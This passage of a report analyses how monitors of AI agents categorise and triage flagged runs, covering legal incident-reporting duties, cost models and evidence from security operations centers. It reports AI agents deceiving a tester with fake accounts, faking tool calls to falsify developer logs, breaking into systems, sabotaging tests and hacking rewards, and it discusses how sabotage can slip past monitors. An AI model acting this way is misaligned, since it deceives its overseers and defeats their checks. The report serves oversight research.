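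The harm done by false alarms differs too. In the earlier example, where 90 of 1,090 flags were real, halting every flagged agent would interrupt about eleven harmless runs for each harmful one. Three Mile Island is a good reason to contain harm before diagnosing it once someone has confirmed that harm is under way, but it doesn't justify treating every flag as an emergency.

### Reporting duties

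Some incidents also have to go to a government, and here the category can start a legal clock. In California, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of the most heavily trained models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, if this results in death or bodily injury
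- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it

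Only deception can require a report before anyone has suffered harm, so a monitor's label of "exfiltration" doesn't settle whether a company has to report. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server and nobody was hurt, the clause on weights would not apply, but the clause on deception might if the model also hid the copying from its developer.

Whom the model deceived also matters. When Mythos 5 created fake accounts during UK AISI's test, it deceived a stranger, which alone would not meet a definition that requires deceiving the developer. The faked tool calls at OpenAI come closer, since they made the developer's own logs wrong. But those agents were in security tests, and someone would still have to decide whether their conduct showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A monitor would help the company's lawyers more by recording what an agent hid, and from whom, than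 by reporting the label "sabotage".

The EU's code sorts serious incidents mainly by their consequences. It is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The table compares its deadlines with California's:

| Event | Rules | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU code | 2 days |
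| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | EU code | 5 days |
| Death of a person | EU code | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | EU code | 15 days |
| Critical safety incident | SB 53 | 15 days |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | SB 53 | 24 hours |

Under the EU code, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and in California it starts when the developer discovers the incident. California's 24-hour report goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that, from January 1, 2027, will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

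The EU code and SB 53 can treat the same incident very differently. If a model copied its weights to an outside server without hurting anyone, its developer could have five days to report it under the EU code but, unless deception was involved, no duty to report it under SB 53. The four break-ins by Claude models also seem to fall outside SB 53's definition, since Anthropic reported no injuries and no attempt to evade its oversight, but the EU code expressly counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches.

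Under both sets of rules, a developer can't wait for a full explanation before reporting. The European Commission's code covers cases where the developer only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that its model caused the harm. The first report has to describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the response so far, but the root-cause analysis can come later. Developers then update the report at least every four weeks and submit a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. In California, a developer has to explain why the incident qualifies, and may amend the report if it learns more.

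These deadlines are another reason for a monitor to report harm and cause in separate fields. If an agent disrupts a power grid, the company may have to report it within two days, and a single label such as "honest error" would leave out the harm that determines the deadline.

It is hard to tell so far how strictly companies will apply California's definition, because the law exempts their incident reports from public records requests. The first annual report on the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed is due on January 1, 2027, according to a state listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, includes the triage of incident information among the choices California has to make in implementing the law.

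In November, the Governor of California presented recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals are not yet law. If California adopts them, the state will have to define what counts as an emergency, and that definition could determine whether a model keeps running.

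## Do categories lower the cost of triage?

A reviewer has to read each flagged run and decide how much attention it deserves before anyone changes a password or reports an incident. If the label "honest error" lets the reviewer finish in five minutes instead of thirty, it saves money even when it doesn't change the response. The risk is that the reviewer will also spend only five minutes on a serious case that was mislabeled as an honest error.

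### A cost model

Suppose a team has two routes, a full review and a short one, and the monitor's label decides which one a run takes. The cost depends on:

- $N$, the number of flagged runs a week
- $\pi$, the share of them that are sabotage (the rest are honest errors)
- $s$, the share of sabotage that the monitor labels as sabotage
- $h$, the share of honest errors that it labels as honest errors
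- $t_F$ and $t_S$, the hours that a full and a short review take
- $m$, the share of sabotage that a short review misses (full reviews miss none)
- $L$, the loss from one missed case of sabotage, measured in reviewer hours

The number of runs that go to short review is

$$n_S = N\,[(1-\pi)h + \pi(1-s)]$$

and the other $n_F = N - n_S$ get a full review. The weekly cost is

$$C = t_F\,n_F + t_S\,n_S + L\,m\,N\pi(1-s)$$

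The first two terms are the reviewers' time. The third is the expected loss from sabotage that the monitor labeled as honest error and the short review then missed.

In a hypothetical week, a monitor flags 1,000 runs, of which 990 are honest errors and 10 are sabotage. A full review takes 30 minutes and a short one takes 5. If the monitor only raises alarms, every run gets a full review, which takes 500 hours. If it also labels each run as honest error or sabotage, and labels 90% of each class correctly, 892 runs get a short review (891 honest errors and one case of sabotage) and 108 get a full one. The reviews then take about 128 hours, which saves 372 hours a week, the work of about nine full-time reviewers.

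Only 9 of the 108 runs labeled sabotage (8.3%) are sabotage. The tenth sabotage case has a different label, so it gets a short review. If short reviews miss half of such cases, the team misses one every two weeks on average and saves about 743 hours of reviewer time for each case it misses. Categories are worth using only if a missed case does less harm than losing those hours, which are about four months of one person's work. A missed case could easily do more harm than that, for example if an agent weakened a safety test that the company then relied on for a year.

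The comparison with 500 hours also overstates the benefit of the categories, because the team could give every run a short review without any labels. That would take 83 hours and miss five cases a week. It is the best option if avoiding one missed case is worth less than 10 hours of the team's time, so in this example the labels help only when it is worth between 10 and 743 hours.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes a similar calculation for an AI model that reviewed drafts written by another AI. When the reviewer overrated the drafter, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. Each wrong figure counted as 600 minutes lost, an average of 135 minutes per draft. Lighter checking would have saved time overall only if each wrong figure had counted as less than about 95 minutes. The test covered one reviewer model, with the time penalties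 written into its prompt.

### What drives the result

The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Full reviews | Hours a week | "Sabotage" labels that are right | Sabotage missed a week | Break-even cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 128 | 8.3% | 0.5 | 743 hours |
| 80% accuracy on both classes | 206 | 169 | 3.9% | 1 | 331 hours |
| 99% accuracy on honest errors | 19 | 91 | 48% | 0.5 | 818 hours |
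| 99% accuracy on sabotage | 109 | 129 | 9.1% | 0.05 | 7,426 hours |
| Sabotage is 0.1% of flagged runs | 101 | 125 | 0.9% | 0.05 | 7,493 hours |
| Sabotage is 10% of flagged runs | 180 | 158 | 50% | 5 | 68 hours |

A developer who can improve a monitor's accuracy on only honest errors or sabotage should usually choose sabotage, because accuracy there mostly determines the losses. Accuracy on honest errors mostly determines the reviewers' workload. Reviewers would hardly notice the improvement on sabotage, since about nine in ten "sabotage" labels would still be wrong.

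When sabotage is rarer, the label "sabotage" is wrong more often, but sorting the queue becomes more worthwhile because fewer serious cases can get the shorter review. The label's precision is therefore a poor guide to whether sorting is worthwhile.

A company also can't show that its labels contain any information by reporting only how much review time they save. A monitor that chose each label by coin flip would send half the runs to short review and save 208 hours a week, while missing 2.5 cases of sabotage.

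The quality of the short review matters as much as the label. If short reviews missed 90% of sabotage instead of half, the break-even point would fall to 413 hours, and if they missed 10%, it would rise to about 3,700. The label may also make short reviews worse, since a reviewer who first reads "honest error" has a reason to look less carefully. Assuming 90% label accuracy is optimistic, because the two categories differ mainly in intent.

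### Would a score or a severity grade do as well?

Sorting the queue in the example requires only the probability that each run is sabotage. A score for that probability could sort the runs at least as well as the label, and often better, because a monitor that names the most likely category would label a run with a 20% chance of sabotage an honest error. If a missed case loses the team 500 hours, the short route saves 25 minutes on that run at an expected loss of 50 hours. With a score, the team can set the cutoff far below 50%.

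However, a general suspicion score would not work. An agent that mistakenly deletes a live folder has done something wrong, so its run would score high. To score such a run correctly, the monitor needs some concept of sabotage, but the reviewer doesn't need to see that label.

Some working systems already sort by a score or a simple feature. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) ranks an AI's diagnoses by a reliability score. The system accepts as many as it can without a clinician's review, as long as the accepted ones meet a target accuracy. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for more break-ins, its first scan looked only for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. That left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review.

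Sorting findings by severity can also sharply reduce the queue for human review. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of an early-stage system of AI agents that audited the accounts of fictional companies. Over 220 runs, the monitors produced 10,453 findings. A simple rule sent "critical" findings to people and left "marginal" ones to automatic tracking, which reduced the human queue to 243.

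The experiment measured the reduction in work but not what the sorting missed. The researchers had planted an error in 100 sets of documents. The monitors produced much the same findings with the errors as without them, so no way of sorting the findings could have led a reviewer to the errors.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing any new method of ranking security alerts with ranking by severity alone. A category scheme for AI agents should have to pass the same test. Two groups of reviewers could work through the same queue, one with only severity grades and the other with grades and categories, while researchers compare the hours each group spends and the cases it misses.

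Some evidence suggests that specific information lowers review costs more than a score does. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the main US food assistance program. It compared reviews guided only by a risk score with a combination of those reviews and AI flags for particular errors. Where both methods reached the target, the score alone typically cost 8 times as much as the combination if checking a flag took 2.5 minutes, and 4.2 times as much if it took 10. But these flags point to a particular error in a particular case, so they resemble a rationale with evidence more than a category.

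### Experiments with graded alarms

Psychologists have long compared yes-or-no alarms with graded ones, which indicate how likely a problem is. These experiments show how people use the extra detail when they are busy. But graded alarms are close to suspicion scores, so the experiments can't establish that categories help.

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz gave people a tracking task to do while watching a display of four numbers. The participants had to judge whether the numbers came from a "signal", and a simulated monitoring system told them how likely a signal was. The researchers found that such systems can improve performance on both tasks, and that the likelihood information does not necessarily demand more attention. However, only four people took part, and these graded alarms beat yes-or-no alarms only when the workload was high.

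Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) ran a larger experiment in Berlin, with 60 people in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. The participants calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system inspected a new container every eight seconds. For each container, they decided whether to repair it. They earned points for correct orders and lost points for wrong decisions about containers.

Half the participants had a system that showed all 68 alerts as red alarms. The other half had one that split the same alerts into 16 red alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 amber warnings that the container was *possibly* faulty. In each half, only some participants could check the raw data before acting.

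| Response | Yes-or-no alarm | Graded system: red alarm | Graded system: amber warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the container, with no way to check | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Checked the data first, when possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Repaired without checking, when possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |

People with the graded system made fewer wrong decisions when they could not check the alarms. When checking was possible, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but the graded group completed more orders. It saved time by skipping most of the checks on red alarms. The published rates imply about 54 checks per person in the graded group and 63 in the other, so the saving was modest.

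A later experiment at the same university, again with 60 people, complicates this result. Nobody could check the data, and the researchers compared four systems that were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones:

- a yes-or-no alarm that went off easily and was right 43% of the time
- a stricter yes-or-no alarm that was right 69% of the time
- a system with one level of warning below the alarm
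- a system with two levels of warning below the alarm

The stricter yes-or-no alarm gave the best results. It missed more faults than the other systems did, but people obeyed it so consistently that they missed the fewest faults overall. The system with two levels of warning beat the easily triggered alarm, but the system with one level did not clearly beat it. None of the four systems led to more completed orders.

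People also simplified the most detailed system. Of the 14 participants who used it, ten ignored most of the lower warnings, and half acted on nearly all of the higher ones, as if they were alarms. Reviewers with a list of ten categories may likewise sort them into ones to read and ones to skip. If so, a better threshold for raising flags could help them more than better category names.

The wider evidence is also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a simulator experiment in which people trusted graded alerts more than single-stage ones and made fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary warnings. But in a 2007 experiment with alerts about conflicting air traffic, Wickens and Colcombe reported that graded alerts had no advantage in how people divided their attention between tasks.

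How people respond to an alarm depends strongly on how often it is correct. In one of four experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, the share of participants who acted on almost every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the share of correct alarms rose from 50% to 90%. When fewer than 40% of alarms were correct, many more people ignored nearly all of them.

This casts doubt on the assumption that full reviews miss nothing. In the worked example, full reviews find sabotage in one run in 12 with categories and one run in 100 without. Both rates are low enough for reviewers to stop expecting sabotage, but the risk is greater with the unsorted queue. If reviewers of that queue missed one case in ten, they would miss one a week. Reviewers using categories would then miss fewer cases and spend less time, as long as the shorter queue kept them attentive. A score that sorted the queue equally well would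 have the same advantage.

### Sending cases to specialists

A category, unlike a score or a severity grade, lets a team work out who should read a case, since exfiltration belongs with the security team and reward hacking with the people who wrote the test.

Without labels, a coordinator has to read each case and choose a team. Suppose this takes $d$ minutes, a case sent to the wrong team wastes $w$ minutes, and the label is right with probability $a$. Sending cases directly by label then saves, on average,

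$$d - (1-a)\,w$$

minutes per case. If the coordinator needs 5 minutes and a wrong turn wastes 15, labels save time once they are right more than two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.4 matched the experts on the form of the problem in 84% of the coding episodes they sampled, and labels that accurate would save 2.6 minutes a case. Its 13.5% accuracy on ATBench's failure modes would lose about 8 minutes a case.

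Using categories to route cases to teams favors a short list, with about one category per team. It also requires a rule for cases with several labels. These are common enough in real coding sessions that Tang and colleagues analyzed which symptoms and causes occur together. A run with both a leaked password and a weak test should probably go to the security team first, because the password stays dangerous while the case waits.

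### Grouping cases with one cause

Categories can save the most triage work when the same problem recurs. In the auditing experiment, 10,057 of the 10,453 findings came from a single defect, a component that read every document as if it were an invoice. One repair would remove nearly all of those findings.

The severity rule kept these findings away from people because their grade was low, but it handled another repeated problem worse. It sent people 243 critical findings, and 220 of them came from the same error in the simulator, not from the system under test. The simulator had counted hidden files as documents, so it expected 20 documents per run when only 10 existed. Boston and colleagues acknowledge this and also report their result without those 220 findings. A reviewer who grouped the findings by cause would have had 24 items to review, the simulator error and the 23 other critical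 findings.

Grouping flags would matter most after a large incident. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff can read about 50 a week. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost two years. If 4,900 of the flags had one cause, reviewers could read 20 of those and all of the other 100, and finish in under three weeks.

A broad category is rarely enough to group runs that need the same fix. Two runs labeled "reward hacking" may have exploited different tests, and fixing one test would leave the other exploitable. The runs in a group should share a specific detail, such as the name of the weak test, the confusing instruction or the leaked credential. Software can often find such groups without a fixed list of categories, by matching those details or clustering the monitors' written explanations. Security researchers treat grouping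 and ranking as separate tasks, and 30 of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed are about grouping.

Grouping can also hide a serious case among harmless ones. If hundreds of agents fail a test because of a known bug and one agent sabotages it, the sabotage will look like another instance of the bug. Before closing a whole group, a team should therefore read a random sample of its cases, plus any case that differs from the rest in what the agent changed or who was affected.

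### What a category scheme costs to run

Computation is probably the smallest expense. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an AI agent that reads health data from patients at home and assigns one of four grades of urgency, at about \$0.34 and 94.5 seconds per case. At that price, labeling 1,000 flagged runs would cost \$340, much less than 372 hours of reviewer time. Long agent runs could cost more, and even at this price, labeling all of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag each week would cost \$34,000. This is another reason to label only the cases left after filtering.

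Most of the work in triage is collecting evidence. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026), an agent takes 175 seconds on average to investigate an account, and the final decision takes 21 milliseconds. A monitor that already gathers evidence for a written rationale can therefore add a category with almost no extra work. Repeating the whole analysis to check whether the answer stays the same takes much more computing. The clinical system described earlier used up to 5.27 consultations' worth of computing per case when it ran each case five times, compared with 1.27 for a single run.

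According to *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a cheap screen before an expensive review saves money only if it costs less than the reviews it avoids. In the worked example, the labels save about 22 minutes of human review per run, so almost any monitor would pass this test. But errors the screen misses never reach the expensive review, so a team has to look for them separately.

Maintaining categories also takes people's time. Somebody has to write the definitions, teach them to reviewers, and update both the definitions and the training when agents begin to fail in new ways. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to sample flagged and unflagged cases after deployment and compare people's verdicts with the monitor's, separately for each version of the monitor. Teams would also need to repeat this comparison when they change the list of categories.

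Disputes over labels add to the work of triage. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested how coding agents respond to limits on what they may do. People made two passes over the flags, and 679 of the 687 records received at least one human judgment. A blind pass rejected all 31 of the automatic checker's raw findings as false alarms.

By a rough estimate, this upkeep is worthwhile only for teams that review many runs. Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 runs every month, each spending 30 minutes per run, and then meet for 15 minutes over each disagreement. If they disagree on 21 of the 100, as Tang and colleagues' researchers did on the form of the problem, this takes about 110 hours a month. A team with 1,000 flagged runs a week saves about 1,600 hours a month in the worked example, far more than the upkeep takes. A team that reads 50 cases a week, as Anthropic's does, would save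 about 80 hours a month at the same rates, less than the 110 hours of upkeep.

Checking that the short route is safe takes even more time. *Counting the Bandages* suggests that a team should skip review of some kind of work only after about $3/q$ audits have found no errors, where $q$ is the acceptable error rate. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 runs labeled "honest error" are sabotage, a team would need about 3,000 full reviews that find no sabotage. Those reviews would take 1,500 hours, which is as much time as the short route saves in four weeks. In the worked example the true rate is one in 892, so the audit would probably find a case and fail.

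Planting staged sabotage in the queue would be quicker, because the team would know in advance which runs a reviewer should catch. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the people who review AI agents' work this way. They cite the US Transportation Security Administration, which projects images of fake weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. They warn that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers would catch in practice, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

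## What have labeled alerts achieved in security operations?

Security teams have handled labeled alerts for years, so their experience is a useful check on the invented numbers in the triage example. A security operations center is the team that watches an organization's computer systems and handles security alerts. Tools on the network and on individual machines send alerts to a central system, which also collects logs. Ndichu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which first-tier analysts make a quick decision on each alert, second-tier analysts investigate the alerts passed on to them, and third-tier analysts look for attacks that no tool has reported.

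An alert usually gives the name of the rule that fired, a short description and often a severity score. Many alerts also have a label from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behavior maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE. The catalog separates tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve) from techniques (how). For example, the commercial product Carbon Black has a rule that fires when someone uses a Windows utility to erase system logs. Its label gives the technique as "Indicator Removal" and the tactic as "Defense Evasion".

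People normally attach these labels when they write a detection rule, so an administrator clearing old logs can set off the same "Defense Evasion" alert as an intruder hiding a break-in.

### False alarms that are technically correct

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security operations center workers and interviews with 21, from seven centers. The figure in the title came from one analyst, who estimated that 99% of the center's alarms were false positives and said the team still had to look at them. The interviews suggest that most false positives were *benign triggers*, where the rule correctly matched its target pattern but the activity was legitimate.

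One security operations center, for example, had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The center couldn't switch the rule off, because real attacks use the same words. A more precise attack category would not have helped the analysts, who needed to know what the customer sold. Another analyst learned to check customers' working hours after a normal lack of traffic on a Friday looked suspicious.

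Analysts also complained about products that describe each alarm in only one sentence and don't show the reasoning behind it. They had more confidence in rules they wrote themselves, which combined several sources of evidence and fit the organization they were protecting.

Interviews show what analysts think of their alarms, but not how often the alarms are wrong. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) counted 115 million network alerts from four years at a US supercomputing center. Only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks, at least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers. The center had nine staff and received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, although from 2020 an automatic system blocked some of the sources.

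An attack category alone would not separate these groups well. The label "password guessing" correctly describes a successful attack, a failed attack and an employee who forgot a password, and the analyst mostly wants to know which of the three it was.

One break-in at the center also shows that labels can describe an attack without explaining it. In November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database and used it to scan other machines and guess their passwords. Of the 1,101 alerts in the published timeline, 1,069 were for the server's attempts to log in to outside machines. Others were for scanning, password guessing and invalid certificates. None showed how the attacker got in. An analyst who grouped the alerts by label would have had a good description of what the server was doing but would still have had to work out why. Network alerts could not detect four of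 the 11 successful attacks in the period, so better labels would not have helped with those four.

### Right answers without reasons

Labels might still help analysts understand the alerts they judge. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes a small field study in which 12 working analysts reviewed six real cases from their own center. They had 30 minutes to say whether each case was a true or false alarm, and why.

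The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but calling every case a false alarm would have scored 67%, because four of the six cases were false alarms. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. In one case, a firewall rule had been set up to allow some developers' traffic. Eleven analysts recognized the false alarm, but only one explained it properly.

In one genuine attack, a machine tried to contact an attacker's server, and some analysts gave only the alert's name, "Suspected Botnet", as their explanation. That answer did not show that they understood the case. Reviewers of AI agents could likewise repeat a label such as "reward hacking".

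The analysts often said that information was missing, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or in a database of the organization's machines. The best performers compared several log fields with that database. The study covered a single center and the analysts were short of time, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the results suggest that an alert should include the relevant facts, such as "this machine is the company's own vulnerability scanner". In the case where that fact explained the alarm, all 12 analysts made the right decision and eight explained it correctly.

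### Three products, one threat

A common catalog should at least let different teams describe the same threat in the same way. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) tested this on 2,251 labeled rules, collected in October 2022, from three widely used commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. They also collected a crowdsourced set of rules, which they analyzed separately.

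To find rules aimed at the same threat, the researchers searched the rules' descriptions for the names of malware, software vulnerabilities, attack campaigns and hacking groups. After checking the matches by hand, they had 191 threats, 37 of which appeared in the rules of at least two products. They then compared the techniques each product had assigned to those 37 threats.

For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products shared a single technique, and the products agreed completely on only one threat. Across all 37 threats, they agreed on 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5%. For the nine threats that appeared in all three products, the three agreed on only four of 141 labels. For FIN7, a criminal hacking group, the products used 14 techniques between them and had none in common.

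Some of this disagreement is harmless. A hacking group does many things, and two vendors may have written rules for different parts of its work. So Virkud and colleagues also looked at rules that detect nearly the same behavior:

| Behavior | Label in one product | Label in another |
|---|---|---|
| Running a Windows tool for looking up internet addresses, with certain options | Elastic: Application Layer Protocol (tactic: Command and Control) | Splunk: Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (tactic: Exfiltration) |
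| Exploiting a 2021 flaw in Linux to gain higher privileges | Carbon Black: Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism | Splunk: Exploitation for Privilege Escalation |
| Passing text through a named pipe (a channel between programs) to take over another user's access | Elastic: Access Token Manipulation | Splunk: Command and Scripting Interpreter; Create or Modify System Process |

Each label is defensible, because the address lookup can carry an attacker's instructions to a captured machine and can also carry stolen data out. The two rules differ by only one optional setting, yet an analyst using Elastic might conclude that an attacker was trying to control the machine, while one using Splunk might start searching for stolen files.

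The labels were inconsistent within products too. Carbon Black had two overlapping rules for the NotPetya malware, and only the broader one had a label for credential theft. Some rules cover too much for one label. A Splunk rule for a certain way of starting PowerShell, a Windows command tool, was labeled with six techniques across five tactics, because the techniques that apply depend on which program started PowerShell.

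When shown the results, one MITRE staff member argued that the inconsistency might not be a problem and could even be useful. That seems fair if an experienced analyst treats the label as a hint and then reads the evidence, but less convincing if software groups alerts by label or managers count the labels.

Virkud and colleagues suggest assigning the technique when an alert fires, based on the surrounding activity. This would help with the PowerShell rule, since the software could identify which program was involved, but it would not settle cases where two definitions in the catalog describe the same act.

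### Coverage of labels is not detection

Organizations often judge a security product by its ATT&CK *coverage*, the share of the catalog's techniques for which it has at least one rule. In a 2020 survey that Virkud and colleagues cite, 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to evaluate how well their products worked. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

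The three commercial products covered between 48% and 55% of the catalog's 191 techniques. Rules with a high risk score covered only about a quarter of the techniques in both Splunk and Elastic, the two products with such scores. Much of the coverage therefore came from rules that analysts are less likely to act on. Risk scores also varied widely among rules for the same technique, so a technique label is a poor substitute for a severity grade.

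Complete coverage would not be a sensible goal either, because a vendor could raise its coverage by writing bad rules for techniques that its product cannot detect well. None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. The researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these and found plausible reasons for 51 of the gaps. For 21 of them, the available detection methods would work badly, often because they would cause large numbers of false alarms. Other techniques happen outside what the product monitors, as when an attacker studies a company's social media pages.

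Having one rule for a technique is also weak evidence that a product can detect the many ways to carry it out. A product that catches one method of stealing passwords and misses ten others has the same coverage as one that catches all 11.

MITRE's own product tests measure something closer to detection. Since 2018, it has staged attacks modeled on known hacking groups and graded what each product reports. According to Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, recent rounds have graded each step of an attack on a ladder:

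- **None:** the product has no data showing that the event happened.
- **Telemetry:** it recorded the event but did not identify it as malicious.
- **General:** it identified the event as malicious, without saying why or how the attacker did it.
- **Tactic:** it also identified the attacker's aim.
- **Technique:** it also identified the method.

The ladder separates seeing an attack step, raising an alarm and giving a diagnosis, while a coverage percentage combines them. Vendors can still summarize the results selectively. CrowdStrike, a security company, claimed 100% coverage of the 20 steps in one staged attack. Shen and colleagues point out that these steps contained 174 smaller ones. The product saw 152 of them and raised alarms for 64, or 37% of the 174.

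A developer of AI agents could make the same mistake by announcing that its monitor covers all 14 failure modes in some scheme. Outsiders would need the monitor's recall on varied examples of each mode to learn whether it works. Grading each result on a scale like MITRE's would show whether the monitor had recorded the act, raised an alarm or named the right category.

### How much work does sorting save?

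The labels that seem to help most in security operations describe what an alert turned out to be rather than what kind of attack it resembles. The largest documented example is Microsoft's guided-response system, deployed since April 2024. It predicts whether an incident (a group of related alerts) is a true positive, a false positive or a benign positive, which is roughly the same as the benign trigger described in the interviews. Microsoft trained it on the grades that customers' analysts had given past incidents.

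Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, report an average precision of 87% and recall of 86% across the three grades, in offline tests on past incidents. They also published a confusion matrix, a table of true categories against assigned ones, for one region:

| Analysts' grade | System: true positive | System: benign positive | System: false positive |
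|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 |
| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 |

In this test, the system labeled 220 of the 1,149 real attacks (19%) as benign or false. Freitas and Gharib describe this error as rare, at 2.4%, but that figure is a share of all 9,160 incidents. If analysts had closed every incident the system labeled harmless, they would have had 88% fewer incidents to investigate but would have missed those 220 attacks.

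Four out of five errors in the matrix involved benign positives. The researchers attribute this mainly to the lack of a standard definition. Centers disagree about when an alert is wrong and when it is right but unimportant, and the system learned from all of them.

In live use, the system grades an incident only when its expected accuracy reaches 90%, which happens for 41% of incidents. Users confirmed rather than dismissed 89% of its recommendations, a figure that includes recommendations for tasks other than grading. This is encouraging, but users may have confirmed grades without checking them, and the researchers did not measure how much time the grades saved.

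The same system also recommends whether to contain an account, isolate a device or stop a virtual machine. Its recommendations were almost always right in offline tests, but the tests covered only alerts for which analysts had taken one of those three actions. Such a recommendation can be useful even if nobody has identified the type of attack.

Other centers have reduced analysts' work by scoring alerts. In *risk-based alerting*, software adds up the risk from many small alerts and flags activity for human review only when the total is high. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) collects results that centers have reported from their own operations. At one, the true positive rate rose from about 7% to 33%. If this rate is the share of reviewed alerts that were real, analysts went from reading about 14 alerts for each real one to reading three. Another center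 reported 80% fewer alerts. These figures don't include attacks that scored too low to be reviewed.

### Tests of AI triage

Newer systems use language models that search logs before judging an alert. Most of the published results come from tests rather than daily operation. Ndichu and colleagues found field evidence in only a small subset of the 87 core studies they reviewed.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of AI agents on past investigations from working security centers. The agents decided whether each alert was actionable. If it wasn't, they chose one of four reasons: suspicious but expected behavior, a flawed detection rule, bad data or insufficient evidence. These reasons are useful because each suggests a different next step, such as recording an exception, rewriting the rule, repairing the data source or collecting more evidence.

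The team of agents scored 0.78 on actionable alerts and 0.69 on the four reasons, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A single agent with the same tools scored 0.66 and 0.54. The team had a false positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for the single agent, but its median time per alert was two and a half minutes, compared with 45 seconds.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on 794 cases. It caught 97.1% of the real incidents and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. For brute-force attacks (mass password guessing), it caught 99.3% of real incidents but rejected only 61% of false alarms. For misconfigurations, it caught 94% and rejected 82.7%. Attack categories are useful here to the developer rather than the analyst, because they show where the system is too cautious and where it misses incidents.

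But 60% of the test cases were real, while at the supercomputing center about one alert in 10,000 was connected with a successful attack. With the same error rates there, the agent would pass on more than a quarter of the harmless alerts, and about one in 2,700 of the alerts it passed on would be real.

In October, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity and asked AI agents to dismiss or escalate 1,247 alerts. Their paper, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, reports that the agents missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts with each of five common ways of organizing their reasoning. The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that the activity was harmless. When one type of agent reviewed its own decisions, it corrected 25 errors but turned 132 correct decisions into wrong ones.

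The researchers then built a system in which one agent commits to a decision, another challenges it, and a third judges between them, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Requiring stronger evidence for dismissal would also suit a monitor of AI agents, since a dismissed flag may never be reviewed again.

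The test was easier than these numbers suggest, however. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated only alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have known in advance to choose those rules, and another attack would have triggered different ones. But in this sample the rule name was nearly enough to identify the attack alerts, and the five ordinary designs still missed a large share of them.

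### Why US agencies stopped numbering their incidents

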